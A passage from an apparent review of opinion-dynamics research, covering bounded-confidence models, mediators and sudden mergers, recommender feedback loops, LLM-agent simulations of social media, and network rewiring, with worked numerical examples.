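The proof depends on two people moving by equal amounts in opposite directions, which the Hegselmann-Krause rule does not guarantee. Suppose ε is 0.25, with ten people at 0, one at 0.2, one at 0.4 and a hundred at 1. In the first round, the person at 0.2 moves down by 0.15 to 0.05, while each of the ten moves up by only 0.018. The person at 0.4 moves to 0.3. The average position of these twelve people moves away from the hundred, and the population's variance rises slightly, from 0.0879 to 0.0880.

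*On Krause's multi-agent consensus model with state-dependent connectivity* (Blondel, Hendrickx and Tsitsiklis, 2008) confirms that the variance occasionally increases, but also shows that the lowest opinion never falls and the highest never rises. The range of opinions therefore cannot widen, and a merger of the whole population still ends with no spread.

Abrupt late mergers also occur in this model, even without newcomers. *Consensus Strikes Back in the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Continuous Opinion Dynamics* (Lorenz, 2006) gives an example with ε at 17% of the opinion range. By the eighth round, the population has formed three large groups with a small group in each gap. The small groups are in range of the large groups on either side and slowly draw them together until everyone agrees, although the arrangement looks stable at round eight.

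Slanina (2014), in *Dynamical phase transitions in Hegselmann-Krause model of opinion dynamics and consensus*, works out how long this takes when there are two large clusters of equal size and a few mediators halfway between them. The mediators draw both clusters inwards until the clusters are within ε of each other. At that point everyone can influence everyone, and the whole population agrees in the next round. The wait is approximately:

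rounds = N / (2M) × ln(2D/ε)

Here N is the population, M is the number of mediators, ln is the natural logarithm and D is the starting distance from the mediators to each cluster. The wait grows with N because everyone in a large cluster averages over all its members, so a few mediators make little difference in each round. D must be less than ε for the mediators to have influence, which limits the wait to about 0.35N/M rounds. With 2,000 people, that is 693 rounds for one mediator and 139 for five. In Slanina's simulations, the waiting times formed separate peaks for one mediator, two mediators and so on.

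This is a clear case of long apparent stability followed by sudden change. It would be hard to forecast, because the forecaster would need to know whether a population of thousands had one mediator or two.

Blondel and colleagues calculate how far apart two clusters must be to withstand a mediator with very little weight. The mediator moves to the weighted average of the two clusters. If that point is within ε of both, the mediator keeps drawing them together, and otherwise it loses touch with the smaller one. For clusters of unequal size, the gap must therefore be more than:

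ε × (1 + size of smaller cluster / size of larger cluster)

For clusters of 25 and 225 with ε at 0.3, this is 0.333, just above the gap of 0.33 in the test by Hernandez and colleagues. If those 250 people followed the Hegselmann-Krause rule and were fully mixed, a single newcomer at 0.6 would bring the clusters within range after three rounds, and everyone would agree on 0.531 in the fourth. In the fully mixed Deffuant model, the same newcomer would probably join the major cluster without affecting the minor one, because the newcomer would not hear both clusters at once.

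Larger populations are more likely to contain a mediator. In one comparison by Blondel and colleagues, 501 people ended up in two clusters that a mediator could have merged. With 5,001 people and the same starting distribution, a few people remained in between and the clusters merged. Slanina likewise finds that, near the boundary between one cluster and two, consensus becomes more likely as the population grows.

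All these results are for fully mixed populations. *On the Convergence Properties of Social Hegselmann-Krause Dynamics* (2019) puts the model on a network and shows that a population can take arbitrarily long to settle only if separate groups merge along the way. Apparent stability can also end in dispersal if people sometimes change their minds at random. In a simulation with such noise in *Non-monotone clustering and energetic regime switching in aggregation-diffusion systems* (2026), opinions first concentrate and then spread out again.

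Hegselmann, one of the model's inventors, writes in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023) that the original 2002 analysis suggested the model's behaviour changes smoothly as the confidence bound ε increases, when in fact the changes are chaotic and can reverse. In the most dramatic cases, a population that reaches consensus at one bound splits at a larger one. Finding every such case requires calculating with exact fractions, because even the slightest rounding error can make the search miss one.

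Greater tolerance can therefore produce more camps, but this result comes from comparing separate simulations with different confidence bounds. It does not describe a population that splits suddenly while its bound stays the same.

Molignini (2025), in *Universality and Invariance in Hegselmann-Krause Opinion Dynamics*, proves that for any set of starting opinions, the dynamics change at only a finite number of values of the confidence bound ε. Under two neighbouring values, opinions develop identically up to a certain round and then diverge. For example, if five people start at 0, 0.18, 0.36, 0.68 and 1, bounds of 0.375 and about 0.387 give the same opinions for two rounds. In the third, the two lowest opinions move to 0.26 under the smaller bound and 0.35 under the larger one. A forecaster with perfect data from the first two rounds could not have determined which bound applied.

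### Changes to the model that do create division

Other rules of influence can increase the spread of opinions without any newcomers. The table shows one conversation between two people with opinions of 0.6 and 0.8, in a population large enough that its average stays at about 0.5. Each rule has a strength of 0.5. The repulsion row assumes a confidence bound below 0.2, so the two people reject each other's views. In the reinforcement row, each person moves by half the other's distance from a neutral opinion of 0.5.

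| Rule | Opinions afterwards | Change in sum of squared deviations | Assumption that matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deffuant | 0.70 and 0.70 | −0.020 | Both people compromise |
| One-way influence | 0.70 and 0.80 | +0.030 | One person never moves |
| Repulsion | 0.50 and 0.90 | +0.060 | People move away from views they reject |
| Reinforcement | 0.75 and 0.85 | +0.085 | Agreement makes views stronger |

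The sizes depend on the chosen strength, so only the signs are worth comparing. When one-way influence moves only one person, the variance rises if that person ends up further from the average of everyone else, and falls if they end up closer.

#### A dominant media outlet

Gargiulo and Gandica added a media outlet to their 2017 model that influences people but never changes its own opinion. On a scale from 0 to 1, the outlet's opinion is 1 and the confidence bound is 0.5, so only people with opinions above 0.5 respond to it. At each step, a randomly chosen person listens to the outlet with a fixed probability, called the media pressure, and otherwise talks to another person.

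Under low pressure, the outlet gradually persuaded nearly everyone to adopt its opinion, but under high pressure it failed to persuade part of the population because it drew moderates away too quickly. For example, someone at 0.6 and a friend at 0.25 can influence each other, and over time the friend might move within range of the outlet. But if the person at 0.6 hears the outlet first, they jump to 0.8 and can no longer influence the friend.

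Without homophily, the people left behind were scattered across the network with few links to each other, so they kept many separate opinions. With strong homophily (β = 30 on the study's scale from −1 to 1), they were mostly linked to other dissenters and gathered into one large counter-cluster. Substantial dissent also appeared at a lower media pressure, about 0.2 instead of 0.4.

This is the best example in these studies of mergers that polarise. The dissenters' opinions converge, but the population becomes more bimodal, as two cohesive groups replace one group and a scattering of individuals. The spread of opinions can also increase. If half the population ended up at 1 and half at 0.25, the variance would be 0.14, compared with 0.083 for the initial uniform distribution.

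The outlet's fixed, extreme opinion creates the division, and homophily determines the form the opposition takes. Gargiulo and Gandica did not measure how suddenly the counter-cluster formed, so their result is better evidence of polarisation than of sudden polarisation.

#### Committed extremists and unequal bounds

People can play the same role as the outlet. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2002 model by Deffuant and others that placed people with very narrow confidence bounds at the ends of the opinion scale. These extremists respond to almost nobody, but people with wider bounds still respond to them.

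Suppose a moderate at 0.5 has a bound of 0.6, which puts them in range of immovable extremists at both 0 and 1. After a conversation with the extremist at 1, the moderate moves to 0.75 and can no longer respond to the one at 0. Meeting the extremist at 0 first would instead have moved them to 0.25, out of range of the one at 1. If moderates meet extremists often enough, chance encounters like these could split the middle of the population. With extremists at only one end, everyone might instead end up there, in an extreme consensus with no spread of opinion.

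Unequal bounds are not enough to produce this split. Li, Luo and Porter (2023), in *Bounded-Confidence Models of Opinion Dynamics with Adaptive Confidence Bounds*, cite earlier simulations in which a mixture of open-minded and closed-minded people was more likely to reach consensus than a population with a single bound. In their own models, each pair's bound grows after a successful compromise and shrinks after a failed one. Across a variety of networks, these populations formed fewer major clusters than populations with fixed bounds. In the extremist model, people divide because the extremists refuse to move and sit at opposite ends of the scale.

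#### Repulsion

In some models, people move away from opinions too distant from their own. If two people at distance d each move away by a fraction μ of that distance, the sum of squared deviations rises by 2μ(1 + μ)d² instead of falling. The average still doesn't change, at least until someone reaches the end of the scale.

In the standard Deffuant model, a conversation between someone at 0.5 and someone at 0.83 has no effect when ε is 0.3. With repulsion at μ = 0.1, it moves them to 0.467 and 0.863. A burst of new links between two clusters that had ignored each other could then drive them apart quickly. This effect depends on people being repelled by distant views, which only evidence about human behaviour can establish.

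#### Reinforcement

In reinforcement models, people with similar views make each other more extreme. These models need a neutral point, because a message moves the listener towards its own side of neutral, even if the listener already holds a stronger view. Starnini and colleagues class a 2020 model by Baumann and others as a reinforcement model. In that model, opinions change more slowly as they move away from neutral, which keeps them from growing without limit.

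Most such models also make people respond more to those who are similar to them. Homophily can then polarise opinion, as many people expect, because two like-minded groups on opposite sides of neutral can each become more extreme without any contact between them. This depends on the assumption that agreement strengthens opinions. The Deffuant model doesn't make that assumption, so a group whose members already agree does not move.

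Reinforcement and repulsion can be difficult to tell apart by watching how people's opinions change. Starnini and colleagues point out that if someone with a negative opinion hears a milder negative one and becomes more negative, either mechanism could be responsible.

Under reinforcement, the outcome for the 225 people at 0.5 and the 25 at 0.83 depends on which opinion is neutral. If neutral is 0.5, the majority's messages don't move anyone, while the fringe's messages draw the majority upwards. Bridge agents could then carry the fringe's view into the mainstream, the opposite of what Hernandez and colleagues found. If neutral is 0.7, each cluster pushes its own members away from the other, and the gap widens. A forecaster who measured every opinion perfectly would still need to know which opinion people regarded as neutral.

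## Simulations in which an algorithm chooses what people see

The models so far differ mainly in how people respond to each other. A recommender changes whom they hear from, and the simplest way to model this is to keep the Deffuant rule but change how the computer picks each pair. Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019) did this in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, which several later models build on. They reasoned that platforms profit by showing people what they will probably like, and that people tend to like views similar to their own.

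### Choosing partners by similarity

Their model has no network, so anyone can meet anyone. The computer first picks a person at random, then gives every possible partner a weight:

weight = (opinion distance)^(−γ)

A partner's chance of being selected is their weight divided by the total weight of all possible partners. The number γ is the strength of the algorithm's bias towards similar people, and when γ = 0 the model is the ordinary Deffuant model. The table shows the chances for someone with only three possible partners.

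| γ | Partner 0.05 away | Partner 0.1 away | Partner 0.3 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 20% | 2% |

The confidence bound still applies after the choice.

Sîrbu and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 500 people for each setting. With ε at 0.35, the ordinary model ends in consensus, but extra clusters began to appear once γ reached about 1.3. With ε at 0.32, they appeared before γ reached 1, and the average was close to two clusters by the time γ reached 1.6. With ε at 0.2, where the ordinary model already gives two clusters, stronger bias pushed the average towards three. With ε above 0.4, everyone always ended up in one cluster. Smaller populations split more easily, and so did populations that started with a gap in the middle of the opinion scale.

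The "polarization" in the study's title is the average distance between two people's opinions at the end of a simulation, which was larger in simulations with a higher γ. Within any one simulation, the sum of these distances falls whenever two people influence each other, as does the variance. If opinions are uniformly distributed at the start, two people are on average 0.33 apart. If the population ends in two equal clusters half the scale apart, the average is 0.25, and in a consensus it is zero. A bias strong enough to turn consensus into two clusters therefore raises the final average from 0 to 0.25 by preserving some of the initial disagreement, but people still end up closer together on average than they began.

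### Slow change that looks like stability

The bias had an even larger effect on speed. With ε at 0.4, where everyone eventually agrees, the time to settle grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4). On a curve that Sîrbu and colleagues plot as a guide, settling takes 35 rounds without bias, 95 at γ = 1 and about 1,850 at γ = 1.5. Each round has as many meetings as there are people. With the bias, people mostly meet others who already almost agree with them, and these meetings hardly change anyone's opinion. Consensus also became very slow when ε was 1, which removes the confidence bound.

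The closest thing to an opinion cascade in this study occurred at ε = 0.32 and γ = 1.1, near the boundary between one final cluster and two. With these same settings, two clusters coexisted for a while and then merged in some simulations but never merged in others, so the outcome depended only on chance.

A rough calculation shows how two clusters can coexist for so long even when they are within range of each other. Suppose the clusters are 0.3 apart, each has 250 people, and everyone within a cluster agrees. The formula would give two people with the same opinion an infinite weight, so Sîrbu and colleagues treated any distance below 0.0001 as 0.0001. At γ = 1.1, only about one meeting in 6,700 would involve people from different clusters, compared with half without the bias.

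That minimum distance is a technical convenience, but it strongly affects the results here. Raising it to 0.01 would make about one meeting in 43 a meeting between members of different clusters. Sîrbu and colleagues used the same minimum throughout, so the general finding that similarity-based selection slows agreement is more trustworthy than any particular number of rounds.

This slowing is the opposite of the abrupt merger that Hernandez and colleagues found, and the algorithm would probably interfere with the mechanism behind that merger. In the earlier example of a bridge agent, the newcomer and a contact from the minor cluster had both moved to 0.74, while the newcomer's two contacts in the major cluster were at 0.5. An algorithm with γ = 1 would pair the newcomer with one of those two about once in 1,200 meetings, instead of two times in three. Neither study tests this combination,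 but the calculation suggests that choosing conversation partners by similarity would slow sudden mergers or prevent them.

The results also seem to contradict Gargiulo and Gandica, who found that homophily helped a population agree. Sîrbu and colleagues suggest that the results differ because their model still lets very different people meet occasionally, whereas in a strongly homophilic network they never do. A second difference, probably at least as important, is that Gargiulo and Gandica's networks were fixed, so people kept hearing from contacts whose opinions had drifted slightly from their own. Sîrbu and colleagues' selection rule instead responds to every change of opinion, making people who have just agreed each other's most likely partners.

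Pansanella, Rossetti and Milli (2022), in *From mean-field to complex topologies*, tested the same selection rule on networks of 250 people and ran each simulation for at most 100,000 rounds, a hundredth of the earlier limit. With bias up to γ = 1.4, random networks and networks with hubs gave much the same results as a fully mixed population. With stronger bias, many simulations ended with dozens of tiny clusters, sometimes about 80, or roughly three people in each. Networks with fewer links ended with more clusters.

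Many of these clusters were still moving towards each other when the simulations ended. The average distance between people's opinions was not much higher with 80 clusters than with three, and in some fully mixed populations it fell as the number of clusters rose. Pansanella and colleagues argue that this unfinished state may be the relevant one, because a real debate may end before people agree.

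This complicates the claim that minor clusters persist. A small group on a platform might keep its opinion because everyone else is outside its confidence bound, or because the algorithm rarely shows it anyone else. The two cases would look the same until the platform changed its ranking. In the second case, removing the bias could lead the group to merge with others who were already within its bound. Judging by the guide curve at ε = 0.4, a population that would have needed 1,850 rounds to agree might then need only a few dozen. The model therefore predicts sudden agreement rather than polarisation, but this still needs testing because none of these simulations changes γ partway through.

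### Recommenders that respond to what users do

The algorithm in these models has direct access to everyone's opinion, but a real recommender has to work from people's behaviour. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) explains that platforms usually predict engagement with a model trained on records of clicks, purchases and viewing time.

One well-known method, matrix factorisation, gives each user and each item a list of numbers, typically 20 to 100 of them, learned from past behaviour. An item's score for a user, which determines its place in the ranking, is the sum of the products of matching numbers. For example, a user with the numbers (0.9, 0.1) and an item with (0.8, 0.3) have a score of 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. An item with (0.1, 0.9) scores only 0.18 for the same user and appears much further down. If the user clicks on the first item, that click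 becomes new training data. The lack of a click on the second item reveals little, because the user may never have seen it. Past recommendations therefore affect the data used to make future ones, which is known as a feedback loop.

*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates a loop of this kind, inspired by endless video feeds such as TikTok's. Each of 500 users has an opinion between −1 and 1 and receives one item at a time for 1,000 steps. The items have fixed positions spread evenly over the same scale. Users never influence each other directly, and the model has no confidence bound.

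Users are more likely to like an item whose position is close to their own opinion. They also watch more of it if it takes the same side as they do, especially if both are far from neutral:

share watched = 1 / (1 + exp(−5 × opinion × item's position))

A user at 0.8 watches 96% of an item at 0.8, 50% of a neutral item and 4% of an item at −0.8. Watching then changes the user's opinion:

new opinion = 0.9 × [w × item's position + (1 − w) × current opinion] + 0.1 × original opinion

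Here w is the share watched. The last term keeps people partly attached to their initial view, a feature taken from the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which predates both bounded-confidence models.

The recommender scores each item by how often the user has liked it, how much of it they have watched, and what share of everyone's recent likes it has received. One setting controls the weight on general popularity. Another, called α, controls how strongly the recommender favours high scores. At α = 7, it is four times as likely to show an item scoring 0.8 as one scoring 0.6, and at α = 18 it is 37 times as likely.

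A jump does occur in this model. In one simulation with α = 14 and 21 items, users received a wide mix of content for about 800 steps. Then an item at 0.1 went viral, the recommender showed it to everyone from then on, and opinions gathered slightly above neutral. The update rule implies that opinions then adjust quickly. Users watch about half of an item so close to neutral, so each step closes 55% of the gap between a user's opinion and where it will settle, leaving about 9% after three steps. Differences between users eventually shrink to about 18% of their initial size.

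Virality looks like an opinion cascade but has a different cause. Likes raise an item's score, which brings more viewers and more likes. It also depended on chance, since it did not happen in every simulation at α = 14.

When nothing went viral, the recommender could increase polarisation. At high values of α, it kept showing users content on their own side, and the average distance from the mean opinion rose by about a third in populations that started mostly neutral but fell in those that were already divided. These figures compare the start of a simulation with its end, so they do not show whether the increase was sudden.

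Davidson and Ye also found a threshold in the recommender's settings. With α set to 7 and 11 items available, polarisation increased when popularity had less than half the weight in the score and decreased when it had more. When the only items were at −1 and 1, users split into two extreme camps, but adding a neutral item reversed this because that item went viral. A small change in a platform's design could therefore have a large effect, although these comparisons are again between separate simulations.

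Sudden polarisation is unlikely in the model because it counts likes from the whole population, so only one item at a time can go viral, except in the two-item case. Davidson and Ye suggest that a recommender which identified groups of similar users could let different items go viral in different groups. If those items were far apart, two groups might move away from each other within a few steps. This is a more plausible route to sudden polarisation than the merger of a minor cluster, but Davidson and Ye leave it to future work.

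In *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) examine what happens when a platform puts too much weight on engagement. Instead of learning from clicks, their recommender uses complete information about everyone's opinions and the network to calculate the recommendations that serve the platform best over an unlimited future. Users' opinions respond to their neighbours, their own underlying beliefs and the recommended position, again with no confidence bound.

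In a simplified version with one user and one topic, let x be the user's opinion and u the recommended position. The platform's benefit at any moment is:

benefit = E × x × u − P × x² − R × u²

E rewards recommendations that match the user's side, P penalises extreme opinions and R penalises strong recommendations. If P and R are both 1 and E is 3, then x = u = 1 gives a benefit of 1, while x = u = 10 gives 100, so the platform gains more as the user becomes more extreme. If E is below 2, the penalties for extreme positions always exceed the reward. More generally, the safe range in this simplified version is E² < 4PR. The full model has more penalties, so its condition is longer.

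Mariano and Frasca show that outside the safe range, the best policy may let some opinions grow without limit, or no best policy may exist. A follow-up, *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026), keeps the model and designs recommenders that stay within the range. These results are a clear warning about how to set an engagement target, but they do not predict a jump. Unstable opinions in a model like this grow exponentially, with no threshold at which they suddenly start to move. The study also does not look at merging clusters.

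In *Socially-Aware Recommender Systems Mitigate Opinion Clusterization*, Schüepp, Dörfler and colleagues (2026) include creators who, like real ones, adapt their content to the users they reach. A recommender that matched content only to users' current opinions caused the creators to form clusters. Taking more of each user's social network into account reduced the clustering but also lowered user satisfaction.

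Starnini and colleagues conclude from a broader set of models that personalisation tends to increase polarisation. They add that firm conclusions are difficult because the outcome depends on both the type of algorithm and the rule for how opinions change. They describe a 2023 model by Bellina and others in which users' ratings and the recommender change together. The model has sharp transitions from disorder to consensus or to polarisation. These transitions, too, appear as a setting varies, not over time in a single population.

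### Language-model agents instead of equations

All these models require a formula for how people change their minds. Some researchers now use a large language model to simulate each person instead, so that the wording of a message can matter as well as its position. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 agents discussing remote work. In one test, adding a dismissive sentence to a post cut the average movement towards its author from 0.23 to 0.06, on a scale from −1 to 1. Under the standard bounded-confidence rules, both versions of the post would have the same effect.

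Each agent has one of 11 opinions, from "as strongly against as you can be" to its opposite, and a level of stubbornness. At each step, one agent writes a short post. The language model then takes the opinion and stubbornness of each agent who receives the post and chooses that agent's new opinion. The main simulations had 200 steps, and the researchers ran each version ten times.

The simulations compared two kinds of recommendation. One added 200 links to the network before the discussion started, as if everyone had accepted a set of suggested contacts. The other left the network unchanged but showed each post to four extra people. Both increased a post's average reach from five people to about nine. Each kind had two versions, one that selected people by shared contacts and one that also used similarity of opinion.

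Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions, was 0.64 without recommendations. All four recommendation methods raised it by a statistically significant amount. The smallest increase, 0.05, came from adding links based on shared contacts, and the largest, 0.12, came from showing posts to extra people chosen partly by opinion. If opinions were measured from 0 to 1, the variance without recommendations would be 0.16 and the increases would be between about 0.01 and 0.03.

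Part of the increase in variance came from people reading more posts. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues therefore stopped each simulation with recommendations once it had reached the same number of exposures as the version without them, which took 113 steps on average. The variance was then between 0.68 and 0.72, still 0.04 to 0.08 higher than without recommendations. They report significance tests for the full simulations but not for this comparison. The standard deviations between runs were around 0.15, larger than the remaining difference. However, each run used the same starting network and opinions for every version, so the comparison is more precise than that figure suggests.

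A bigger problem is that the instructions to the language model describe how a post may strengthen the reader's existing view, persuade them, or provoke them into moving further away. The first and third effects are the reinforcement and repulsion rules that can increase the spread of opinions in ordinary equation-based models. Across the three language models tested, agents who read a post from the other side moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases. The simulation therefore shows that recommendations can increase polarisation among agents who react in these ways, but it provides little independent evidence that people do.

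The agents behaved a little as if they had a soft confidence bound. They were most likely to change their opinion when a post was 0.4 to 0.6 away from it, equivalent to 0.2 to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and much less likely when the post came from the opposite extreme. But the agents' prompt also included a statement that a convincing post "close to" the reader's own view may be especially persuasive, which may partly explain this pattern too.

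The study does not test for sudden change. It tracks the variance, the average distance from neutral and the number of reinforcing interactions, none of which would identify a small cluster joining a large one. Its curves also average ten runs, which could hide jumps in individual runs.

### Whether such agents can stand in for people

Supporters of these simulations can point to some successes. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) cites research in which agents reproduced 76% of experimental findings in marketing, and it also compares the effect of a simulated platform intervention with a field experiment on people. This is a sensible test because a simulation may be useful for comparing two versions of a feed even if its individual agents are not very realistic. The study also warns that agents may vary less than people do and that results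 can change when researchers repeat a test.

Many simulations have had much weaker checks. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) criticises researchers for relying on whether the output seems plausible or matches overall statistics, and instead compares agents with real users' behaviour. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) notes that earlier validations of simulated debates did not compare individual agents with matched human participants. Some compared the results with mathematical models, including bounded-confidence models. Agreement between a simulation and a model cannot help to establish whether bounded confidence describes people, because neither includes human participants.

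Studies also disagree about the direction of the errors. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers simulate social media discussions with language models trained to be helpful and agreeable, the agents often drift towards consensus. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues told their agents that they did not need to be polite, balanced or agreeable, and found substantial polarisation even without recommendations. The difference may have several causes, but it suggests that a few lines of instruction could matter as much as the recommender under study. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) argues that researchers must show that such simulations are valid rather than assume it, which seems right because the results could easily depend on the prompt.

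*GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) treats its simulation results as hypotheses because language models flatten the differences between social identities. This flaw is especially serious for predicting mergers, which can depend on a few bridge agents or mediators. A simulation that accurately represented the average user could still give the wrong result if it left out those few unusual people.

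## Simulations in which an algorithm suggests whom to follow

In the growing-network model of Hernandez and colleagues, people make their links when they arrive and keep them permanently. Users of real platforms unfollow accounts and follow new ones, often from a list of suggestions. Modellers call it rewiring when someone drops one link and forms another. Rewiring could help a fringe group merge with the mainstream by creating contacts between them, or keep it separate by removing existing ones.

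### Two large groups or many small ones

In a voter model, each person holds one of two opinions and sometimes copies a randomly chosen contact. The adaptive version also lets people change their contacts. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (Veider, Jäger and Tang, 2026) uses an adaptive voter model to compare a free choice of contacts with suggestions limited to friends of friends, as in features like "People you may know".

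The main simulations start with 100 people, half with opinion 0 and half with opinion 1. At each step, the computer picks one person at random. With a fixed probability, that person replaces one of their links with a link to someone who shares their opinion. Otherwise, they copy a random contact's opinion. For example, someone with opinion 1 and four contacts, three of whom hold opinion 0, has a 75% chance of switching whenever they copy.

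Under global rewiring, the new contact can be anyone with the same opinion. Under friend-of-a-friend rewiring, the new contact must also be a contact of a current contact, and if nobody qualifies, the link stays as it was. Veider and colleagues ran 500 simulations for each setting. They used random networks, networks with hubs, and small-world networks, in which people's contacts tend to know each other.

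Without rewiring, everyone ended up with the same opinion. With global rewiring, the network split into two separate groups of nearly equal size, one for each opinion, once the rewiring probability passed a clear threshold. Friend-of-a-friend rewiring had no such threshold. Even a low rewiring probability broke off individuals and small groups, and the largest connected group shrank smoothly as the probability increased. The separate groups most often had about eight members on small-world networks and 18 or 37 on the other two kinds.

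The linking rule explains the difference. When people can link only to friends of friends, new links cannot rejoin parts of the network that have separated, because a friend of a friend is always in the same connected part. A person who loses their last link also cannot gain another. Under global rewiring, people can link to like-minded strangers, and these links keep joining fragments that share an opinion.

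These results count against the idea that friend suggestions make division sudden, at least in one sense. When simulations with these suggestions are compared by rewiring probability, small groups break away even at low probabilities, instead of the network holding together until a tipping point and then splitting in two. But Veider and colleagues report changes over time as averages, so their results do not show whether any single network broke up abruptly.

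They conclude that friend-of-a-friend rewiring increases polarisation, because it leaves the two opinions more evenly balanced at the end, in groups that agree internally. Measured by spread, the variance is (1 − M²)/4, where M is the difference between the two opinions' shares of the population. An even split gives 0.25, an 80-20 split gives 0.16 and consensus gives zero. Every simulation starts with an even split, so the spread begins at its maximum and can never end up higher. Friend-of-a-friend rewiring preserves more of the initial disagreement by separating people before they copy each other, but it does not create any new disagreement. (The paper's conclusion reports that this kind of rewiring makes the balance more uneven, which contradicts its own results.)

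Because opinions in this model are binary, a small group also cannot drift towards a larger one. Small groups persist because nobody outside can link to them, not because their opinions are outside anyone's confidence bound. They became less common when people had more links so, as with opinion cascades, results from networks with about four links per person may not apply to users who follow hundreds of accounts.

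### Unfollowing people who disagree

*An Adaptive Bounded-Confidence Model of Opinion Dynamics on Networks* (Kan, Feng and Porter, 2022) adds rewiring to the Deffuant model. Most of its simulations have 1,000 people with about ten links each. At each step, the computer removes one link between two people whose opinions differ by more than a tolerance threshold. One of the two then forms a new link, choosing each possible contact with a probability proportional to 1 minus the opinion distance. Five linked pairs then meet, and if a pair's opinions are within the confidence bound ε of each other, each person moves a tenth of the way towards the other's opinion.

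The preference for similar people is mild. Someone 0.1 away is 1.8 times as likely to be chosen as someone 0.5 away. Under the degree-plus-homophily rule at β = 15, the ratio would be about 400 for two equally popular people. The networks still became highly segregated at low tolerance because people kept replacing distant contacts until hardly any remained.

Without rewiring, these populations reached consensus once ε exceeded about 0.26. With rewiring and a low tolerance threshold, some settings required an ε of about 0.34. Gargiulo and Gandica found the opposite on frozen networks, where homophily lowered the ε needed for consensus, probably because people on a frozen network cannot drop the moderately different contacts who draw them towards the centre. When rewiring is allowed, with ε at 0.3 and the tolerance threshold at 0.1, a contact whose opinion is 0.2 away can still persuade someone,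 but the link between them can also be dropped.

The effect was weaker in larger populations. With 5,000 people, the transition to consensus was near ε = 0.28 whatever the tolerance threshold, but rewiring still made consensus less common just below that point. At ε = 0.26, almost half of the simulations without rewiring reached consensus, compared with fewer than 20% of those with rewiring and a tolerance threshold of 0.1. The larger networks also had about 50 links per person instead of ten, so either the population size or the number of links could explain the weaker effect.

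Kan and colleagues define a minor cluster as one with less than 5% of the population. When the tolerance threshold was 0.1, the number of minor clusters rose as the confidence bound increased, although a wider bound normally brings more agreement. With a wide bound, moderates quickly agree with each other and then drop their contacts at the ends of the opinion scale before those contacts have moved towards the middle. Most of the people left behind had started with extreme opinions, and they ended up alone or in groups of two or three.

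So minor clusters can persist when people rewire their links, at least as tiny remnants. Rewiring might also prevent such clusters from merging with the mainstream. In the earlier bridge-agent example, a newcomer at 0.65 had contacts at 0.5 and 0.83. With a tolerance threshold of 0.1, the newcomer could lose both links before either contact had much influence, but both would be safe if the threshold equalled the confidence bound of 0.3. Neither study tests this, but the example suggests that a forecaster would need to know how readily people unfollow each other as well as how readily they change their minds.

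Segregation can also outlast the disagreement that produced it. In one simulation with ε at 0.24 and a tolerance threshold of 0.32, everyone appeared to agree on an opinion near the centre, but there were two subgroups whose opinions differed by about 0.0003, with signs of matching communities in the network. Kan and colleagues call this pseudo-consensus and find that it often takes a long time to settle. They suggest that people who start with moderate opinions act as bridges that hold such a network together.

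### Suggestions based on shared contacts

The rewiring rules described so far depend on opinions, which a platform may not know. Many friend suggestions instead rely on the structure of the network, for example by recommending people who share many contacts with the user. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, find that such suggestions can produce networks that favour polarisation even if nobody is trying to avoid disagreement. People who share many contacts often share opinions too, so the suggestions can create echo chambers.

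*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) examines recommendations that use similarity in both people's opinions and their network contacts. In the model, contact with the other side can draw people's opinions together or push them further apart. In populations where people differ in how they respond to such contact, linking people who had few contacts in common moderated opinions.

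The recommender's effect also depends on the starting state of the network. Cinus, Minici and colleagues, in *The effect of people recommenders on echo chambers and polarization*, ran simulations with a bounded-confidence model and a quite different model of how people form beliefs. In both, recommending people to follow significantly increased echo chambers only if the network started with considerable homophily. If the network already had echo chambers, the recommender made almost no difference.

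A recommender may therefore have its largest effect at an intermediate stage, when like-minded people have begun to gather but have not yet separated. This makes it hard to generalise from one platform to another. Evidence from outside simulations is of limited help. The review *Consensus or conflict?* finds direct evidence mainly for recommenders' effect on what people see, while the evidence for effects on behaviour and relationships is scarcer and less consistent.

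### Which comes first, segregation or polarisation

A population can reach the same divided state in two ways. People may form separate opinion groups and then drop their links to the other groups, or they may sort themselves into like-minded networks and then develop distinct group opinions. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen (2026) use a Hegselmann-Krause-type model to study what determines whether the opinion groups or the network split comes first.

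The model has 500 users, each following about 15 others, with opinions between −1 and 1. The confidence bound is 0.45, equivalent to 0.225 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step, users see posts from the accounts they follow and ten posts chosen by a recommender. Three things then happen:

1. Each user moves part of the way towards the average opinion of all the posts within ε of their own opinion.
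2. With a fixed probability, a user unfollows someone whose post was outside the bound and follows the author of a recommended post inside it.
3. Each user publishes a post. It usually expresses their own current opinion, but with a fixed probability they instead repost something they saw that was within the bound.

The first step follows the rule:

new x = x + μ × (average of posts within ε − x)

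For example, suppose a user at 0.10 follows three people who post at 0.30, 0.50 and 0.90, and the recommender adds a post at 0.20. The posts at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 are within 0.45 of the user, and their average is 0.33. With μ = 0.05, the user moves to 0.112. The user may also unfollow the person at 0.90 and follow the author of the recommended post.

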